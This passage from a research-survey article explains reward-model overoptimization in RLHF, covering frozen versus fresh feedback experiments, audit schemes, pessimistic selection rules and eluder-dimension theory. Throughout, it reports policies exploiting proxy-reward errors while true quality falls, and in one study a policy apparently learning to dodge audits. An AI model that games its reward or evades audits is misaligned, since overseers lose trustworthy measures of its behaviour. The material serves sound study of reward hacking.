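Real reward models do generalize from one answer to another, so this limit might not have applied to them. Aouad and colleagues tested the limit with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per question. With error-free labels, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold score. The exact shape is uncertain, since plain ln *M* fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but growth is very slow under either formula. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln *M*) rises by only 40%.

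Many developers now use a language model, given a written list of criteria called a rubric, to grade tasks that no program can check. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models this way on medical and science questions and had a stronger judge, not used in training, grade the results. On a separate set of medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias would shift all its scores equally, so it could not make them fall while the training judge's scores rose.

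Yang and colleagues then removed a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the policy could not rely on satisfying the same criteria every time. With about half the criteria removed, the drop in science shrank to 16.4 points, but most of the decline remained. The method makes the proxy harder to exploit but adds no information about the true reward.

A grader that does better on a fixed test isn't necessarily safer to optimize against. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that graders which reason before they score consistently beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but that their advantage shrank, and often reversed, when developers trained a policy against them.

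A decline can also begin very early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out cases fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, while its proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007. If that were the total for a whole answer, accuracy could have moved at most about 6 percentage points from its starting level, so the figure is probably an average per token. A KL limit that looks strict in a training log may therefore allow a large change in behaviour.

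Developers can make the policy avoid answers whose scores are uncertain, or collect new judgments on its latest answers and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated this retraining in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, but some remained after four.

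## Experiments that compare fresh and frozen feedback

When a policy trained against a frozen reward model fails, the reward model may have been poor from the start. To find out whether freezing caused the failure, researchers can train the same kind of learner with and without feedback on its own choices, keeping everything else as similar as possible. Between 2017 and 2021, three teams did this, mainly with video games, where the game's own score can serve as the true reward.

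### All the labels at the start

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used RLHF to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without seeing the score. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior and were sent new clips throughout training, so the reward model kept receiving labels on the agent's recent behavior.

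In one experiment, the team instead collected all the labels at the beginning of training. They used the usual number of labels, 700 for each robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. A program supplied the labels by choosing the clip with the higher true reward, so human error can't explain the result.

Agents trained only on early labels performed poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the reward model captured only part of the true reward because the agent's behaviour changed after labelling stopped. The first clips showed an untrained agent acting at random. Such an agent often misses the ball and rarely scores, so its clips probably contain much more evidence about losing points than about scoring them.

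This is a severe test, since random play is about the least informative behaviour to label, while developers of language models start from a policy that already writes reasonable answers. The experiment also does not show whether freezing a reward model does any harm once the model has become good.

### Freezing a reward model that had worked

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addressed that question with nine games. Its agents learned from expert demonstrations as well as comparisons. On the full schedule, a run used 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and the rest during training. The team then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent had an apparent advantage, because its reward model had already learned from all the labels.

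Across the nine games, the new agents never did significantly better than agents whose reward model was still learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their game scores plummeted. This is probably because the labels had corrected the reward model's errors only for behaviour the original agent had shown. A new agent can learn in a different order and reach behaviour that nobody has labelled.

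Agents with fresh feedback also exploited errors in the reward model. Their game scores sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but these drops were temporary. As in a bandit, acting on an error produced the data that corrected it. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it appeared in the clips, and training on the new labels lowered the reward model's score for it. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen.

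Freezing the reward model did serious damage in only three of the nine games, the three that the team had chosen because they are hard to explore. In the other six, a well-trained reward model was usually good enough to keep using.

Most of these runs also used a program as the labeller. When human contractors made the comparisons, agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be making progress, and the resulting rewards could leave it repeating behaviour that achieved nothing. The labels were fresh, but like the doctor's records of next-day relief, they did not measure the outcome of interest, which here was the game score.

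### Learning from another agent's choices

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) studied agents that receive true rewards, but only for choices that another agent made.

The agents estimate the total reward that will follow each available action, and usually take the action with the highest estimate. In the *tandem* design, an active agent plays the game and a passive agent only watches. Both have the same architecture and train on identical batches of the active agent's experience, in the same order. They differ only in their networks' random starting values.

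The passive agent generally learned far less, and the team reproduced this result across 57 Atari games. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. When the passive agent overrates a move, the active agent may almost never try it, so the training data contain little evidence that the move is worse than estimated.

The *forked tandem* design removes the difference in starting values. The researchers trained one agent for part of its budget, then copied it. The original stopped learning but continued to play, and the copy trained on the resulting data. Although the copy started with a strong policy and trained on data from that same policy, its performance collapsed rapidly in all but the easiest games. When the copy instead trained on a fixed store of experience from several earlier versions of the agent, it declined more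 slowly, but the outcome was similar. An agent that played well could therefore come to play badly when it trained without feedback on its own changes.

One possible cause was *bootstrapping*, in which an agent updates one estimate partly from its other estimates, so an error in one can spread. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by giving the passive agent the update targets that the active agent had computed. The passive agent's estimates were then no longer inflated relative to the active agent's, but the performance gap narrowed only slightly. The collapse also occurred when they removed bootstrapping and fitted the network to the total rewards that followed each action.

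They concluded that the problem comes mainly from the network's wrong guesses about actions that are rare in the data, and that bootstrapping amplifies it. These guesses can cause harm even when estimates aren't too high overall, because one bad action only needs to rank above the good ones. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse.

The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. These percentages may not carry over to language models, since they come from one type of learning algorithm on Atari games. Online agents of this type can also fail to correct their estimates. Still, the experiment shows that true rewards aren't sufficient if they all concern another agent's choices. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that this kind of training is unstable on almost any fixed dataset without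 strong constraints on the agent.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

Labelling a language model's answers continuously is expensive, so developers often alternate between labelling and optimization. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production RLHF is rarely a single pass, because developers repeatedly update their preference data and reward models. Wolf and colleagues studied this process, called *iterated RLHF*, over four rounds. Each round had four steps:

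1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. A labeller chose the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model learned from the labels, starting from the same base network each time.
4. A policy trained against that reward model for 6,000 steps.

The reward model stays frozen throughout the fourth step, so the policy can exploit the reward model's errors until the next round of labels. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters provided the labels and measured the true reward. Most settings had eight runs with different random seeds.

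In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at high divergence. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats.

Pooling may have succeeded because of the amount of data, since a pooled reward model has 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. Another setting controlled for this by discarding the old comparisons and training only on the latest 1,000. It had no more labels than the first round, but they covered answers from a policy that had already been optimized, and it also avoided the collapse. This is the study's best evidence that labels help more when they cover what an optimized policy writes, though it comes from only four seeds because the team ran short of computing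 power.

Gains levelled off after about three rounds, before any method had eliminated overoptimization. When the reward models were small, combining old ones worked less well than pooling the data. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling.

The worst results came from policies that continued from the previous round instead of restarting. After they overoptimized again in the second round, their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted from the original model, with reward models trained on the same mixture of old and new data, improved in every round. Long optimization had reduced the variety of the continuing policies' answers, so there were few better answers for the new reward models to reinforce. Policies that started partway between the original model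 and the trained policy improved on average, but the most damaged runs did not recover.

A bandit agent can switch options as soon as its estimates change, but here a damaged policy could not use better reward models. Restarting avoids this, though it discards what the policy had learned.

The gold model is a more convenient judge than a person. It applies the same standard in every round, whereas human raters disagree, get tired and may miss a well-hidden mistake. The gold model also defines the true reward, so a policy that exploits its flaws counts as a success. The study shows that small reward models can move closer to a larger model's judgments when they receive new labels, but it doesn't show whether human raters would catch the same exploits.

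### Updating the reward model continuously

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared four schedules on a larger scale. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on up to 200,000 comparisons, which arrived in batches of 64.

| Method | Answers that the labeller compares | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Written by the original policy | Trained once, then frozen |
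| Periodic | Written by the latest retrained policy | Retrained every 400 batches |
| Online | Written by the current policy | Updated after every batch |
| Online with exploration | Pairs from the current policy whose outcome is most uncertain | Updated after every batch |

For the last method, the team added a hundred small networks to the reward model, each making its own prediction. The current policy writes 16 answers to a question, and the labeller sees the pair on which the predictions differ most. This method selects pairs only by how much the reward model is likely to learn from a label, whereas UCB1 also favours options with high estimates.

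All three methods that used fresh labels did much better than the offline method with the same number of comparisons. With exploration, fewer than 20,000 comparisons were enough to match the offline method's result with 200,000. The team also projects a thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million comparisons, but that figure extrapolates the curves well beyond the data.

The offline method kept whichever saved version of its policy performed best on a test set, so a late decline from overoptimization can't explain why it fell behind. It fell behind because it learned less from its labels. The experiment therefore supports the claim that fresh labels are efficient more strongly than the claim that they prevent reward hacking. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied all the labels and also judged the final policies, so the objection to gold models applies here too.

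Fresh labels alone did not make training stable. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Saving an earlier version of the policy or learning more slowly limited the decline but sacrificed performance. Asghari and colleagues fixed the problem by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. Without the constant, the signal is the predicted probability that an answer beats its rival, minus one half, so adding it slightly strengthens encouragement and weakens discouragement. This part of the improvement came from the training rule, not the feedback.

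Developers can also leave the reward model frozen and send some true measurements straight to the policy. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this with random audits, using the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. An audited answer received its gold score instead of the proxy score, minus a fine if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance.

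Without audits, the gold score levelled off, and 41% to 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The team then varied the audit rate and adjusted the fine to keep their product constant. Raising the rate from 2% to 20% increased the policy's win rate with an independent judge by about 4 percentage points, while rare audits with heavy fines barely helped. The extra information may matter as much as the deterrent, since auditing at 20% gives gold scores to ten times as many answers as auditing at 2%.

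Per audit, random audits worked as well as audits aimed at suspicious answers. Under the targeted rule, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for triggering an audit, an early sign that the policy was learning to avoid audits.

### When updates fail and frozen graders hold up

A reward model can mislead a policy even when it receives true labels on the policy's latest choices. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) simulated a policy that searches a ten-dimensional space for a single peak of true reward. In every round, the reward model received the exact true reward for five new choices and trained on the 50 most recent choices. The policy first approached the peak, then drifted away.

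This was most likely when the reward model's network was too small to represent the true reward. A small network shares its parameters across all options, whereas UCB1 keeps a separate average for each, so correcting the network's estimate for one option can create an error in its estimate for another. Larger networks often improved the result substantially.

Gauthier and colleagues also tested a remedy on a language model with a billion parameters. They penalized answers that the reward model appeared to overrate. Excluding ties, the remedy won 55% of comparisons when they estimated the overrating from successive versions of the reward model, and 63% when they used the labeller's true preferences instead. The test was small, and only the last layer of the reward model was trainable.

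New comparisons can also weaken a bias even if the labels don't count against it. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the first round of training pushed the share of biased answers from the policy towards 100%. When that policy wrote pairs of answers for relabelling, both answers usually had the bias, so the choice between them no longer favoured it. Retraining on the enlarged dataset reduced the bias over later rounds, but the policy's win rate also improved less.

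Updating a grader on corrupted feedback can be worse than freezing it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) examines agents whose observed reward includes a bonus for cheating. A reward model that kept learning from those observations would learn to predict the bonus, so the paper's comparison uses a reward model frozen before the cheating began. The frozen model was adequate in tasks where it had already captured the true reward, but it led to reward hacking where it had not.

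Some frozen graders remain accurate under optimization. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained language models on mathematics against a frozen network that predicts whether a solution will be correct. In the runs that stayed healthy, the network's ability to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones showed no significant trend over 310 steps. Results depended heavily on how the training used the score. When the policy trained on the network's raw, continuous score, its success rate on AIME 2026 competition problems reached 29.2%, against 25.0% for a policy trained with true answers. Every version that used the continuous score declined later in training, as the policy exploited the network's remaining bias about solution length.

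## Pessimism as the remedy when no new data will come

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent has tried option A 1,000 times, with an average reward of 0.70, and option B twice, with an average of 1.00. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.74 for A's true average reward and 0.04 to 1.96 for B's. An optimistic agent compares the upper ends and chooses B. That makes sense if the agent sees the rewards that follow, because a few dozen trials would probably show whether B is better, and the agent could return to A if not. If the agent must commit to one option for good, choosing B means relying permanently on two trials that may have been lucky.

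The *lower-confidence-bound rule* (LCB) instead subtracts the confidence width from each option's average and chooses the option with the highest result, which here is A. This rule is the standard form of *pessimism*.

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu et al., 2021) gives a short proof that the rule works. Suppose every option's true reward lies within its interval. The chosen option's true reward is then at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best option's lower bound. The best option's lower bound is at most two widths below its true reward, so the agent loses at most twice the width of the *best* option's interval. For UCB1, the limit was twice the width of the *chosen* option's interval, which shrinks only if the agent keeps receiving results. Pessimism needs no further results, provided the data already contain enough trials of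 the best option.

*Coverage* describes how well the data represent the options a good policy would choose. Theorists measure it with a coefficient that is higher when coverage is worse. They divide the policy's probability of choosing each option by that option's share of the data, then average this ratio over the policy's choices. A policy that always chooses A has a coefficient of 1,002/1,000, or about 1, and one that always chooses B has a coefficient of 501.

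### Three sources of loss

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the loss from learning on fixed data into three parts. For a single choice, let *b* be the best option, *c* the chosen one, *r* the true reward and *s* the estimate the agent ranks options by. Then

*r*(*b*) − *r*(*c*) = [*r*(*b*) − *s*(*b*)] + [*s*(*b*) − *s*(*c*)] + [*s*(*c*) − *r*(*c*)].

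The first bracket is the *intrinsic uncertainty*, the error in the estimate for the best option. Which option is best doesn't depend on the data, so this error averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The second is the *optimization error*, which is never positive when the agent picks the highest estimate. The third is the *spurious correlation*, the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, which tends to be positive because of the bias that Smith and Winkler described.

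Suppose A's true reward is 0.69 and B's is 0.50. The table shows the three parts for an agent that ranks options by their averages and for one that ranks them by their lower bounds.

| | Ranked by average | Ranked by lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Option chosen | B | A |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Optimization error | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| Spurious correlation | 0.50 | −0.03 |
| Total loss | 0.19 | 0.00 |

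A valid lower bound never exceeds the true reward, so the spurious correlation can't add to the loss. However, the intrinsic uncertainty no longer averages zero and can reach twice the best option's width. This is a good trade if the data cover the best option well, since its width is then small. As long as the intervals hold, the true reward of the agent's choice will also be at least as high as the lower bound forecast.

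Jin and colleagues proved their result for problems with many successive decisions, where the spurious correlation is harder to avoid because the data must cover many situations as well as many actions. Their algorithm subtracts the same quantity that optimistic algorithms add as an exploration bonus. No method can remove the intrinsic uncertainty, and when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they show that no method can improve much on the algorithm's worst-case guarantee.

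### Why optimism does no worse in the worst case

Xiao and colleagues qualify the case for pessimism. They study rules that choose the option with the highest value of

average reward + α/√*n*,

where *n* is the option's number of trials. A positive α gives an optimistic rule, a negative α a pessimistic one, and zero a greedy one. For any fixed set of trial counts, they prove that all three kinds are nearly *minimax optimal* over a suitable range of α. This means that their worst-case expected loss is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest that any rule can achieve.

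The least-tried option determines the worst case. The pessimist loses about 0.3 by choosing A if B's true reward is 1, while the optimist loses about 0.7 by choosing B if its true reward is close to 0. Another million trials of A would not reduce either loss.

There is also no rule that comes close to the best possible result on every individual problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule has some problem on which its loss is many times that of another reasonable rule, and this ratio has no upper limit as the data grow. When feedback continues, bandit algorithms can meet this kind of standard in the long run.

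The case for pessimism therefore depends on which problems are likely and what the agent needs to beat. Suppose the data contain many trials of some options and only one trial of each of the others. Pessimism does well if at least one good option is well tried. Optimism does well only if, for some good option, every worse option is well tried, which is less common. If five of ten options are chosen at random to be well tried, the upper limit on the loss is lower for pessimism in at least 251 of the 252 possible choices. In simulations with two options, each rule had the lower actual loss about half the time, and pessimism had it more often as the number of options increased.

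Xiao and colleagues also propose judging each rule's loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the best option's reward, even when that option is known. Pessimism is nearly optimal by this standard, while greedy and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily worse. But the standard partly favours pessimism by design, because large losses count for less when the data contain little information about the best option.

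A more practical argument compares the new policy with the *logging policy*, the one that collected the data. The logging policy is often current practice, such as the treatments a hospital already gives, and a replacement that does worse is hard to defend. If the intervals contain the true values, the pessimist's choice is worse than any given option by at most twice that option's width. Averaging this limit over the options in proportion to their trials gives a limit on the loss relative to the logging policy. For A and B it is about 0.09, because B, with its wide interval, accounts for only 2 of the 1,002 trials. The optimist's choice could be worse than the logging policy by about 0.70.

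### Starting with old data and then receiving feedback

Many agents begin with a fixed dataset and then receive fresh feedback. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, show that whether an optimistic or a pessimistic rule works better depends on how long the agent will run. The worst-case regret of LCB, the pessimistic rule, grows linearly with the number of rounds, because the agent may never try a good option that the old data neglected. The regret of an optimistic rule eventually grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. In a short run, though, an optimistic agent may spend most of its rounds on neglected options and have too few left to use what it learns.

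Their algorithm switches between the two rules by calculating an exploration budget in every round. If the budget is positive, the agent chooses the option with the highest upper bound. Otherwise, it chooses the one with the highest lower bound. The algorithm calculates the budget by comparing the agent's guaranteed reward with a benchmark slightly below LCB's first lower bound. Each cautious round, past or still to come, adds a small amount to the budget. Each exploratory trial subtracts the amount by which the explored option's lower bound falls short of the benchmark.

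A parameter α sets the allowance. With A and B, the confidence level used above and α = 1, the allowance is about 0.09 per round and the benchmark is 0.57. B's lower bound is 0.53 below the benchmark, so one trial of B uses about six rounds' allowance. The agent tries B immediately if it knows it has at least seven rounds, and never tries it if it has six or fewer. With α = 0.1, the minimum rises to 69 rounds.

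For a run of known length, Sentenac and colleagues prove that the shortfall against the logging policy is at most about 1 + α times the bound for LCB. Regret against the best option is bounded by a term like UCB's plus an extra term that grows as α falls. Developers therefore still have to decide how much short-term loss to accept. When the old data cover all options evenly, or the new rounds greatly outnumber the old trials, there is little reason for caution, and an optimistic rule does well by both measures.

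### Keeping a language model close to its data

A developer who trains a language model against a frozen reward model is in the same position as the agent that must commit to A or B. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) ask how much of the resulting overoptimization comes from missing information and how much from algorithms that make poor use of the data.

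They start from a link between coverage and error. Suppose the reward model's root-mean-square error is ε on answers from the starting model, which also wrote the answers that people compared. Let the new policy's coverage coefficient, *C*, be the average under the starting model of the squared ratio of the new policy's probability for an answer to the starting model's. Changing the policy reweights each error by this ratio, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward model's average error on the new policy's answers is at most ε√*C*. Limiting *C* therefore limits how much the policy can gain from the reward model's errors.

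The usual penalty on KL divergence does not limit *C* well, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer once in a million replies and the new policy gives it in 10% of replies. The KL divergence is about 1.06 nats, less than the 1.4 nats for best-of-10 sampling, but *C* is about 10,000, compared with about 5. This answer may not appear in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's average error on the new policy's answers could be 100 times ε.

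*Chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself, apart from a constant, so penalizing it restricts *C* directly. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the ideal policy can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as likely as before under a KL penalty, but at most 11 times as likely under a chi-squared penalty.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question that has one safe answer, worth 0.5, which the starting model gives half the time. In the version used here, two rare answers each appear once in 2,000 replies on average. One is worth 1, and the other is worth 0, like all the remaining answers. If people compare 1,000 pairs of replies, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears. The data then can't show which rare answer is worth 1, and the reward model may give the high score to the wrong one.

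With a weight of 0.05, the policy under a KL penalty then gives the worthless rare answer about 96% of the time. Under a chi-squared penalty of the same weight, it does so 0.6% of the time and otherwise gives the safe answer. Equal weights may not make the two penalties equally strict, so it is fairer to compare each at its best weight. At those weights, the KL policy gives the safe answer about 94% of the time, and the chi-squared policy 99.8%. No method could reliably find the excellent answer from these data, but the KL policy also loses reward that a policy could have kept using the same data.

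At least some overoptimization is therefore avoidable without new labels. The paper's algorithm, χPO, changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, and χPO adds the ratio itself. With the right weight, χPO can perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. DPO's guarantees require the data to cover every policy that training might produce.

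Both guarantees assume, among other things, that the language model can represent the ideal policy under the penalty. The best weight also depends on the coverage of the policy the developer hopes to match, and Huang and colleagues note that it is unclear how to choose that weight from the data.

### A cautious alternative to best-of-N

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to a model that has finished training. They prove that no way of choosing among its answers can guarantee a loss much smaller than ε√*C*, where *C* now describes how well the model covers the good answers. Best-of-N sampling may not reach this limit, because a larger *N* brings in more wrongly scored answers along with the good ones. Even with the best *N*, the loss can be as large as about ε^(2/3). Ignoring coverage and constants, if ε is 0.001, the loss can be 0.01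 instead of 0.001.

The alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples *N* answers and calculates a cutoff from their scores. It then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, stopping at the first one it accepts. A parameter β sets the degree of caution.

Suppose one of ten answers scores 1.0 and the others score 0.5. Best-of-10 sampling always returns the one that scores 1.0. The cautious method sets a cutoff so that the answers' margins above it average β. With β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.45, so the top answer has a margin of 0.55 and each of the others has a margin of 0.05. The method then picks the top answer with 55% probability and each of the others with 5%.

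This matters most when *N* is large. Best-of-10,000 sampling failed with the grader that hugely overrated one answer in 1,000. If such flawed answers get the maximum score of 1 and β is 0.1, they make up at most 1.1% of the cautious method's target distribution, however many answers it samples. The method's accuracy may still fall as *N* grows, but not below a guaranteed level.

Huang and colleagues tested the cautious method on school mathematics problems, using a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and up to 8,192 answers per question. The benefit depended on the quality of the reward model. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N sampling lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's unaided answers, while the cautious method changed accuracy by less than the margin of error. With the two strongest reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12–13%, with best-of-N slightly ahead.

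Many of the differences across all tasks were not statistically significant, even though the comparison favoured the cautious method by using that method's best β but a fixed, very large *N* for best-of-N sampling. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong questions make the method's advantage hard to see, because their theory predicts that best-of-N sampling with a well-chosen *N* can be nearly optimal on such questions.

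### Missing data and overconfident estimates

Pessimism offers no improvement where the data are missing. If B's true reward is 0.95, an agent that follows the LCB rule loses about 0.25 in every round by choosing A, and without new trials of B it will never learn that B is better. A cautious language model has the same limitation, since it will rarely give an excellent answer that the starting model almost never gives, even if the reward model scores that answer correctly.

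The method also needs reliable estimates of uncertainty. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) describes two conflicting requirements. The set of plausible rewards must be large enough to include the true ones, but a larger set weakens the guarantee. For separate options, the first requirement is easy to meet. Widening the intervals by half is enough for all 100 of them to contain their true rewards with 95% confidence. But this calculation requires a count of each option's trials, and a neural network has no such count for an answer it has never seen.

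Developers often train an ensemble of several networks instead and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. For a reward model, they can take the lowest score in the ensemble, as Wolf and colleagues did in some of their simulations, or subtract a penalty that grows with the disagreement.

Ensembles can be unreliable on their own. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) attributes earlier practical failures of pessimism to poor uncertainty estimates. Its agents learn several estimates of long-term reward and subtract a penalty based on how much those estimates differ. Early in training, these differences are a poor measure of uncertainty, so a second penalty keeps the policy close to the actions in the data, then gradually fades. The combination matched or outperformed earlier methods on a standard set of control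 tasks. The second penalty is consistent with the finding by Ostrovski and colleagues that agents trained only on another agent's experience can collapse.

An ensemble also can't reveal an error that all its members share. If every reward model in it has learned to reward length, they will all give a padded summary a high score.

Pessimism also doesn't help when the data measure the wrong thing. If the doctor who records next-day relief as a cure has 1,000 patients on each treatment, the lower bounds are about 66% for the worse treatment and 56% for the better one, so the LCB rule chooses the worse treatment.

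## Self-correction when there are too many options to try

An agent that receives fresh feedback can discover good options that a pessimistic agent would never try, but only if it can run enough tests. UCB1 starts by trying every option once, which a language model can't do. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so each test must also change the estimates for untested answers.

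To generalize in this way, the agent starts with a *model class*, a set of reward functions that it treats as possible. For example, the class might contain every weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its length and number of citations. After each test, an optimistic agent drops the functions that fit the results badly, then tries the option with the highest reward under any remaining function.

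### Counting the possible surprises

An option is surprising if a function can match all the earlier results and still be wrong about that option. The *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, is the length of the longest possible run of surprises. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, use the following version. Let *f*\* be the true reward function and ε the error that counts as a surprise. The dimension is the largest *m* for which there are options *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ and functions *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ in the class such that, for every *i*,

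|*fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) − *f*\*(*xᵢ*)| > ε and Σ (*fᵢ*(*xⱼ*) − *f*\*(*xⱼ*))² ≤ ε²,

where the sum covers all *j* < *i*. The second condition makes *fᵢ* nearly correct on every earlier option, and the first makes it wrong about the next one. The full definition takes the longest run for any error size of at least ε and any true function in the class.

If there are *K* options with unrelated rewards, every option can be a surprise, so the dimension is *K*. If the reward is a weighted sum of *d* features, *d* well-chosen tests almost determine the weights, and the dimension is about *d* ln(1/ε). Some classes that are far from linear also have a small dimension. For example, suppose each option is a list of 30 yes-or-no features, and its reward depends only on whether the number of yeses in some hidden subset of the features is even or odd. There are about a billion options, but Li and colleagues show that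 there can be at most 30 surprises.

Foster and Rakhlin use the dimension to limit the regret of an optimistic agent. If the class contains *N* functions, then with probability at least 1 − δ the regret over *T* rounds is at most a constant times

√(*E* · *T* · ln(*N*/δ)),

where *E* is the eluder dimension at an error size of 1/√*T*. The number of options does not appear in the formula. As with UCB1, the agent can lose much only in rounds when it is very uncertain about the option it chooses, and the limit on the number of such rounds is proportional to *E*.

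### A needle in a haystack

A slightly more complicated class can have an enormous dimension. A *ReLU neuron*, a basic unit of many neural networks, outputs zero until a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and then rises in a straight line. Suppose each option is a point *a* on a sphere in 100 dimensions, and its reward is max(0, θ·*a* − 0.9), where θ is a hidden point on the same sphere. The reward is zero except in a small cap around θ, which covers about one part in 10³⁷ of the sphere. Almost every test therefore returns zero, which rules out only the values of θ in an equally small cap around the tested option.

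For a neuron with *d* inputs, Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension is at least (*R*/4ε)^(*d*/2), where *R* limits the size of the weights and threshold. A large eluder dimension doesn't always make a problem hopeless. Foster and Rakhlin describe a single-neuron problem where a different algorithm does better than the eluder dimension suggests. But for neurons with a threshold, Dong, Yang and Ma (2022) prove in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* that the number of tests any algorithm needs grows like (1/ε)^(*d*−2), even if the rewards contain no noise.

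The flat region causes the difficulty because tests there don't show which way to go. If the neuron's output instead always rises with a slope between μ and *L*, the dimension is at most about (*L*/μ)² · *d* ln(1/ε). The logistic curve, which converts a score *u* into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), is an intermediate case because its slope is never zero but shrinks exponentially as *u* moves away from zero.

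Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that for logistic models with scores between −*S* and *S*, the dimension can grow exponentially with *S*. They *localize* the dimension by counting only surprises from functions that are already close to the truth, which reduces it to about *d* times a logarithm. The regret bound still has a separate term that is exponential in *S*, but this term grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) had pointed out in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that this term could grow in proportion to the number of rounds in an earlier version, which the 2026 text corrects.

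It is unclear how much localization matters at realistic sizes, because the exponential factor in the lower bound for logistic models is at most e^(*S*/4,300), which is barely above 1 when *S* is 10.

### Optimistic agents can choose the wrong tests

Every method fails on the needle problem, but Dong and colleagues also describe a problem that is hard only because the agent is optimistic. The true reward is linear, so an agent that knew this could learn the reward from about *d* noiseless tests. But the agent's model class consists of two-layer neural networks, which can also represent a linear function with a narrow spike added somewhere. After every test, some remaining network still has a spike at an untested option, so the optimistic agent tries that option next. Each test eliminates only an exponentially small share of the networks, so the agent needs exponentially many tests.

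Their alternative algorithm, ViOlin, fits a model that predicts both the reward and how it changes near the current option, then moves to the option with the highest predicted reward instead of searching for spikes. ViOlin reaches an approximate local maximum, meaning an option that small changes barely improve, and the number of tests depends on the complexity of the model class instead of the number of dimensions. With a linear reward, a local maximum is also the best option overall. But in the needle problem, every option in the flat region is a local maximum, so the guarantee is of little use.

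An optimistic agent can also ignore very useful tests. In an example from Foster and Rakhlin, there are 1,024 ordinary options with rewards between 0 and 1, and ten special options with rewards of 0 or −1. Each special option's reward reveals one binary digit of the best ordinary option's number. A few trials of each special option would identify the best of the 1,024, but the agent never tries them because it chooses options by the highest reward they might give, and theirs can't exceed 0.

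### When the truth is outside the model class

These guarantees assume *realizability*, meaning that the model class contains the true reward function. As with UCB1, the proof requires the highest reward the agent considers possible to be at least the best option's true reward. This is guaranteed only while the agent still considers the true function possible. If the true function is outside the class, every function the agent considers may underrate the best option, and the agent may never discover this from its tests.

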